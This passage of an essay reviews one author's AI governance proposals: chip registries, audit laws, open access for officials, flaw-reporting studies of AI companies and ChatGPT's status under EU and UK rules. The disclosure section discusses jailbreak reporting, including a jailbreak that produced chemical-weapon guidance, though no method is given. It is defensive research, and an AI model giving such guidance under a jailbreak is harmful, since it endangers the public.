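The group also criticised SB 53 for lacking a robust requirement for outside verification. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent AI verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the second law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would end up with its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

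The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* goes further than the provisions that Xinhua describes. Those provisions determine who may carry out the assessments that companies need to comply with state law, while other laws determine whether a developer needs an audit at all. California has therefore addressed Jones's complaint about missing credentials more fully than the complaint that nobody had to be audited.

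Legislators have been quicker to adopt other policies in the toolbox. SB 53 also requires transparency reports, creates channels for reporting critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. These measures mostly require companies to disclose information. Licensing and customer checks would let someone refuse permission, which may be why legislators have been slower to adopt them.

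### Liability, insurance and priorities

A reader told Jones that the toolbox had left out liability and insurance, and Jones added the comment to the article. The reader suggested making AI companies pay for much more of the harm they cause to third parties, requiring them to carry insurance, or both. Some proposals would impose strict liability for catastrophic risks, so a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. If insurers price the risk accurately, dangerous developers pay higher premiums, much as a pollution tax charges companies for the damage they do.

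The omission matters because liability works differently from most of the list. A regulator using licences or audits has to know what safe conduct looks like, whereas strict liability leaves that to the company, which usually knows more. But liability is weakest against the disasters that worry Jones most. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and insurers have no history of such events to calculate a premium from. Jones had covered a small part of this problem under taxes, with a levy on AI companies to pay for harm caused by firms that go bust.

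The reader wasn't sure which heading the suggestion belonged under, but that matters little in a catalogue. Jones sorted the practices alphabetically within each group, which is why compute governance comes first. An official can use such a list to check whether a draft policy has missed an option, learn what a practice involves before meeting the people who promote it, or borrow an approach from banking or aviation.

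A regulator with a small budget also needs to know what to do first, and the list doesn't show this. Jones does make some judgements within the entries. He considers it nearly impossible to put a robust watermark in AI-written text, and doubts that taxing automation would do much about the most serious risks. But readers can't easily compare the entries by cost or effect, or see which ones depend on others. For example, customer due diligence achieves little unless filtering or monitoring uses the risk profiles, and a whistleblower needs somewhere to take a report.

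Choosing the right practice may also matter less than having a regulator that acts. Jones points to the UK's data protection regulator, which can fine companies that break the law. Companies had told it of 50,000 data breaches likely to put people at risk, but it had issued only 43 penalties since 2018.

### Research that officials can't open

In the toolbox, Jones complained that organisations often charge for access to AI standards, which keeps most policymakers and many independent researchers from reading them. Jones made the same complaint about academic research in January 2025, in *Policymakers don't have access to paywalled articles*. According to the essay, the papers they need are often inaccessible to staff at several major US and UK government departments, the EU and the UN, including some who are directly responsible for science and technology policy.

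Jones heard of a chief scientific adviser who had to rely on Sci-Hub, which distributes pirated papers, and of a ministerial office that took on interns for their university logins. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials often had to ask academics on secondment to fetch articles for them, which caused delays when speed was essential. Most of this is second-hand, and Jones names no department, so the stories show that some officials lack access to papers but not how common this is.

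A LessWrong reader described a similar case in an unnamed US department, where key officials did not read the newsletter *SemiAnalysis* because they would have had to pay for it themselves. Another reader suggested asking the publisher for free subscriptions. The reply was that US rules broadly prevent government employees from accepting gifts worth more than $20. They then discussed a discount for all federal employees, which would probably be legal, but officials would still have to pay something.

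Jones disagreed with people who told him that officials don't need journal access because think tanks read the research and pass it on. He granted that this can work, but thought it too slow in a crisis or a fast-moving field. Few think tanks write policy summaries about catastrophic risks from AI or biotechnology. Many also lack journal access or cover too many subjects, and may produce confused accounts of the research, which officials can't detect if they can't read the original.

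Jones disagreed with those who argued that officials wouldn't read the papers even if they could. Jones had seen officials use open-access papers well, discuss recent preprints (papers that authors post online before a journal accepts them) and write to authors for copies. Officials who go to that much trouble want to read research, though they may not be typical. Jones claimed only that many of the most influential decision-makers behave this way.

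Paul Marshall, who formerly ran an association of British universities, is more doubtful in *Does open access to research provide the potential for improvements*. He says officials have no time to sift through so much research, however easy it is to obtain. Ministers wanted short briefings with clear answers, and policy often began with a phone call asking for one immediately. Similarly, a LessWrong reader said researchers often avoid journals even when they have access, and rely on Wikipedia and social media.

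Marshall also gives an example that supports Jones. In 2003, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell attacked the US government's use of test scores to judge schools, relying on an article he had found with a simple internet search. It had appeared two weeks earlier in an open-access journal. So free access can affect policy even if no minister reads the paper, as long as a good writer does. Marshall wants academics and civil servants to develop policy together from the start, as an institute in New South Wales has tried to do. That would help with the lack of time, but it would include only the academics whom someone thinks to invite.

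Another objection was that much AI research is already free on the preprint server arXiv. Jones conceded that the problem was smaller for technical papers, but said many governance researchers, especially those from other academic fields, seemed intent on publishing in journals that officials can't read. Jones also acknowledged a possible bias, since BlueDot meets many people early in a career change who have projects they want to publish.

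US policy has moved in Jones's direction. In 2022, the White House told federal agencies to make the research they fund free as soon as a journal publishes it, instead of allowing delays of up to a year, as before. *Federal Research* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that seven of the nine agencies it examined had updated their plans or policies. But GAO warned that the agencies' annual spending on publishing charges could triple, because publishers that lose subscription income will charge authors instead. The policy doesn't cover research that foundations or companies fund.

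Authors can avoid these charges by following Jones's advice to post a preprint, put the paper on their own website or share a summary on a forum such as LessWrong. Jones also asks them to write in plain English, or at least to add a readable summary if a journal requires academic prose, which partly answers Marshall's objection about time. He advises citing free sources where possible. Authors often cite journal articles to seem credible, but Jones had never seen this matter much in government, where a paywalled citation usually meant that readers couldn't get to the source.

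In a footnote that complicates that last piece of advice, Jones says that many policy ideas come from blog posts, Twitter threads and preprints, and that officials swap in more reputable-looking citations shortly before publication. If so, looking reputable matters for the published document, even if it doesn't influence the decision. Counting the open-access papers in official reports would then be a poor test of Jones's argument, because the citations may not show what anyone read.

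### Plain definitions

Officials and newcomers may have access to a text but not understand its terms. While choosing readings for BlueDot's courses, Jones noticed that people in AI safety take many terms for granted that almost nobody has explained well somewhere easy to find. In *AI safety content you could create*, Jones asked readers to write short definitions, perhaps for Wikipedia or as LessWrong tags. Jones considered this slightly less important than writing the case studies and plans also requested there, but a good way for a beginner to start.

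Jones wanted the term "critical period" explained, and briefly defined it as the time after AI becomes extremely capable, perhaps about as capable as people in most areas, when decisions have very high stakes for the future. Most people expect it to last only months, weeks or even days. It ends either when the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI has become negligible, at least for long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully, or when a terrible future has become unavoidable.

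Jones warned that different communities use the term "critical period" differently. Even this definition is partly unclear, because it combines a level of capability with a level of danger. If AI reached human level but the world had strong defences, people could reasonably disagree about whether the critical period had begun. An official who hears that the period will last only weeks therefore needs to ask what the speaker thinks would start it.

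## Whether rules for AI companies can be enforced

Officials who understand a rule still need to find out who is breaking it and make them stop. In 2024, Jones proposed a way to track AI chips, tested whether companies were keeping a promise they had made, and argued that an existing cybersecurity law covered OpenAI.

### A register of AI chips

Training a highly capable model takes data, algorithms and large amounts of computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control, because anyone can download Common Crawl, a collection of 250 billion web pages, and researchers publish important algorithms in journals. But AI chips are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that large-scale AI development is hard to hide, since it often needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.

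That report also suggested an international chip registry, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. Jones worked out how one might run from day to day. An international non-profit would keep the register under the name OHGOOD, short for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. (GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit AI.)

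Suppose a company makes a $40,000 AI chip. Under Jones's proposal, it would give the chip a unique identifier and send the details to OHGOOD. An ordinary serial number would do at first, but Jones wanted identifiers that are hard to remove or forge and that software can check remotely. A small secure component could hold a secret key and use it to sign messages, which would help an inspector confirm that the chip is genuine. Such components cost less than a dollar when sold separately, but this one would have to be part of the AI chip, or someone could swap it.

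When a cloud company buys the chip, both sides would confirm the sale within about a week. The buyer's confirmation is needed to stop a seller from keeping a chip and claiming to have sold it. OHGOOD would check the identity of each account holder, including who ultimately owns the company, so that nobody could hide behind a shell company. If a gamer bought a powerful graphics card, OHGOOD would record the sale and stop tracking the card. Investigators could use the retailer's order number to trace it later.

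The cloud company may then rent the chip to an AI developer, perhaps by the hour. The register has to record the rental too, because leading developers often don't own the chips they use. In 2024, OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Jones suggested that renters authorise the cloud company to log rentals on their OHGOOD accounts, much as people let one app connect to another.

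Owners would also report chips that are destroyed, lost or stolen. Jones expected few large reports of this kind because owners usually sell their old chips. A company that reported losing thousands of chips might therefore face an investigation.

Jones wanted the register to be public by default, rather than visible only to governments, or only to governments and approved researchers. Publication would make dangerous uses harder to hide, let outsiders study who controls computing power, and spare OHGOOD from guarding a secret database. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already publishes the locations of its members' nuclear reactors. Jones recognised that the data might help thieves intercept shipments, and that a country might discover how far behind it was and rush to catch up. That rush would worsen the coordination problem, though secrecy can also make rivals assume the worst.

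Jones suggested making owners cooperate through a treaty that requires states to enforce registration, and through national regulators that can fine or prosecute. Companies that repeatedly broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips worldwide, similar to economic sanctions. Jones also proposed a refundable deposit, which might be easier to set up because it would need agreement at only one narrow stage of the supply chain.

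Jones gave the example of a deposit of 5% of the chip's price, or $2,000 for a $40,000 chip. The chip's owner would get back $400 a year for five years. Someone who bought the chip after two payments could still collect $1,200, so they would have a reason to register the purchase. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and owners with inaccurate records could forfeit part of the deposit. If nobody claimed a payment, the authorities would investigate the last known owner.

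These sums might persuade ordinary companies to keep good records, but they wouldn't stop a determined cheat. Someone who hides 10,000 of these chips has spent $400 million on them and risks losing at most $20 million in deposits, an amount that falls each year. The deposit would then be useful mainly as a warning that something is wrong, and somebody would still need the legal power to enter the building. Chip makers also have little reason to volunteer for a scheme that makes their products more expensive, so a government would probably have to impose it.

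A LessWrong reader called the proposal solid but doubted that most of the danger would come from big data centres. Jones and the reader disagreed partly about whether somebody will find an algorithm so efficient that individuals can train dangerous models. Jones thought this unlikely, and expected large companies to be the first to train models that pose advanced misalignment threats. But Jones conceded that individuals could plausibly cause a catastrophe by misusing a model, particularly after fine-tuning it (giving it some extra training). A register would do little to prevent that, because fine-tuning can take far fewer chips than training a model from scratch.

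Even without an international register, the United States has since acted on rented chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. This supports Jones's view that it isn't enough to know who owns a chip.

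The US rule is stronger than a register in one way, since officials can refuse a licence. But the US imposes it on a rival, and it doesn't help China check what American laboratories are doing. A public register could help each side check the other, which would make an agreement to slow down easier to trust.

Other proposals combine record-keeping with the power to withhold chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends a scheme called Plan A by comparing it to US controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these medicines and buyers such as pharmacies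 must register and accept inspections. The comparison is a good reply to people who find chip registration sinister, but it is less helpful on international enforcement because American pharmacies are all regulated by the same government.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the US and UK governments, AI companies promised to help outsiders report flaws. These include flaws in a company's computer systems and model vulnerabilities, which are safety or security flaws in the AI model itself. A common model vulnerability is a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

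In February 2024, Jones reviewed the reporting procedures of 16 companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, and sent test reports to see whether the procedures worked. Scores ranged from 1 to 20 out of 20, with a mean of about 11. A company could have scored 17 just by listing a contact email address and responding to queries, but 12 of the 16 scored lower.

Companies handled cybersecurity flaws much better than model vulnerabilities, perhaps because they had more practice. Those that used one procedure for both also did better. Jones found a simple press email address for every company within minutes. So the companies knew how to be easy to reach, although answering technical reports takes more expertise than answering journalists.

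In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies on all eight US commitments. They used 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the commitments and judged each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The mean score was 52%. For the commitment on outside reporting, the mean was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

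| Company | Jones, February 2024 (out of 20) | Wang and colleagues, outside reporting, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 20 | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 18 | Not scored separately |
| Microsoft | 18 | 100% |
| Inflection | 16 | 50% |
| Meta | 14 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 100% |
| Cohere | 12 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 100% |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0% |
| Adobe | 6 | 50% |
| Amazon | 6 | 50% |
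| IBM | 5 | 0% |
| Palantir | 5 | 0% |
| Scale AI | 4 | 0% |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0% |

Jones gave NVIDIA full marks and OpenAI 12, while Wang and colleagues gave NVIDIA nothing and OpenAI full marks. The scores probably differ mainly because the two studies measured different things, though they are also dated ten months apart. Jones looked at whether a researcher could find the right contact and get a response. Wang and colleagues looked for bounties, contests or prizes, and for bug bounty programmes (which pay people for reporting flaws) that covered AI. A LessWrong reader had told Jones that bounties were worth tracking.

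Both approaches have a basis in what governments asked for. The US commitment is about rewards, while the UK government wanted clear, public procedures that work. A company could satisfy one government without satisfying the other. Even the US text is vague in places. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and let the public check whether companies have done so. A regulator would need the same precision to enforce a binding version.

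Jones's scores are nearly three years old, so they are weak evidence of how any of these companies behaves today. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied a much wider group of 264 companies and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Among companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had none. But companies with a channel may not accept reports of the flaws that matter most for safety. The paper found that policies treated techniques for copying a model as in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% of the time.

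In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that the leading developers still had large gaps in how they handled jailbreak reports in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several of these developers. According to the article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report one that helps with biological or chemical weapons, a researcher had to be accepted onto a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google, which Jones gave full marks in 2024, pointed people to feedback buttons in its products. These didn't acknowledge reports or leave room to explain how a jailbreak worked.

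In October 2025, Barton-Cooper in effect repeated Jones's test with a real flaw, a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper reported it to the email address that xAI's bounty programme gives for such problems and got only an automated reply. xAI had not signed the 2023 US commitments, so this didn't break a promise to the White House.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may ignore reports because a record of a known flaw could help people sue them. If so, voluntary promises are weakest where a company has the most to hide. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement, but only after the US government had reportedly suspended access to its Fable 5 model over such risks. Government pressure seems to have led to this change when the 2023 promises had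 not. Anthropic had no equivalent channel for biological or chemical weapons.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that the largest ones had diluted key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool meant to make reporting less dependent on each company. It sends reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988, but companies can still choose not to respond.

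### ChatGPT as a search engine

In October 2024, Jones argued that a regulator already had legal powers over OpenAI through the NIS Regulations, the EU and UK cybersecurity rules. A regulator with such powers doesn't have to rely on a company's goodwill. Jones is not a lawyer and told readers not to treat the argument as legal advice.

A company is a "relevant digital service provider" under these rules if it:

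- provides an online search engine, an online marketplace or a cloud computing service;
- has more than 50 staff, or a turnover or balance sheet of at least €10 million;
- has its head office or a nominated representative in the EU or UK, which the rules require of foreign companies that offer these services there.

OpenAI easily passes the size test and operates in both places, so the argument depends on whether ChatGPT is a search engine. The regulations define a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject, using a keyword, phrase or other input, and that "returns links" to relevant information. Jones thought ChatGPT met this definition because it can search the web in response to a prompt and list its sources with links.

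OpenAI would then have to take appropriate measures to protect its networks, computer systems and buildings, and plan how to keep its services running. It would also have to report incidents that substantially affected those services, including those not caused by a cyberattack. In Britain the reports would go to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which could inspect the company, demand information and impose penalties. Jones criticises the ICO in the toolbox for issuing so few penalties, so the law could apply to OpenAI but have little effect on it.

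The rules also miss some of the risks that worry AI safety researchers. For example, someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model without interrupting ChatGPT, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI would have to report the theft as an incident affecting its search service.

The European Commission has since classified ChatGPT as a search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, from 31 August 2026, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer queries. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

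The decision puts ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier, for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA since 2024. A company spokesperson agreed, saying that ChatGPT search "operates as a search service" under the DSA (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*).

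This supports Jones's reading but doesn't settle it, because the definitions differ in a way that matters for chatbots. The NIS definition that Jones used refers to links, while the DSA's refers to results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) identified the legal question as whether a service that writes its own answers can count as a search engine. Such a service fits a definition based on results more easily than one based on links.

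The EU replaced its original cybersecurity directive with NIS2 in October 2024, the month Jones published the argument. NIS2 takes its definition of a search engine from an earlier EU regulation that also says "in any format". Jones's conclusion is therefore stronger in the EU than under the text Jones analysed, since it would be odd for regulators to treat ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA but not under NIS2. In Britain, the argument still depends on ChatGPT providing links with its answers.

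The DSA designation also doesn't replace cybersecurity law. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections or users' mental health. It must also pay for independent audits. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. These duties concern ChatGPT's effects on its users and society, so they would not necessarily make OpenAI protect its models from theft.

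The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would amend the NIS Regulations, and Jones had thought it might extend them to more AI providers. Comms Council UK (2026), a trade body, reported that the Bill would introduce new definitions of search engines and other digital services. It would also widen the definition of "incidents" to include events capable of affecting a company's systems, which might include a break-in where someone steals a model without disrupting the service.

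The trade body expected the Bill to become law in mid-2026, but the House of Commons was still considering changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). One late government amendment should help officials learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details in further legislation after consulting the industry, so it is too early to know what AI companies will have to report.

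Jones's list of other companies is also out of date. The NIS rules already covered Google, Microsoft and Amazon in 2024 because of their cloud services, and Jones thought Perplexity, an AI search company, probably qualified too. Jones doubted that Claude was a search engine because it couldn't browse the web, though Anthropic's service for developers might count as cloud computing. That reason no longer applies, because Anthropic added web search to Claude in 2025. Burges Salmon notes that the Commission looks at what a service does, whatever its maker calls it. On the same reasoning, the NIS rules probably now cover Anthropic, Jones's current employer.
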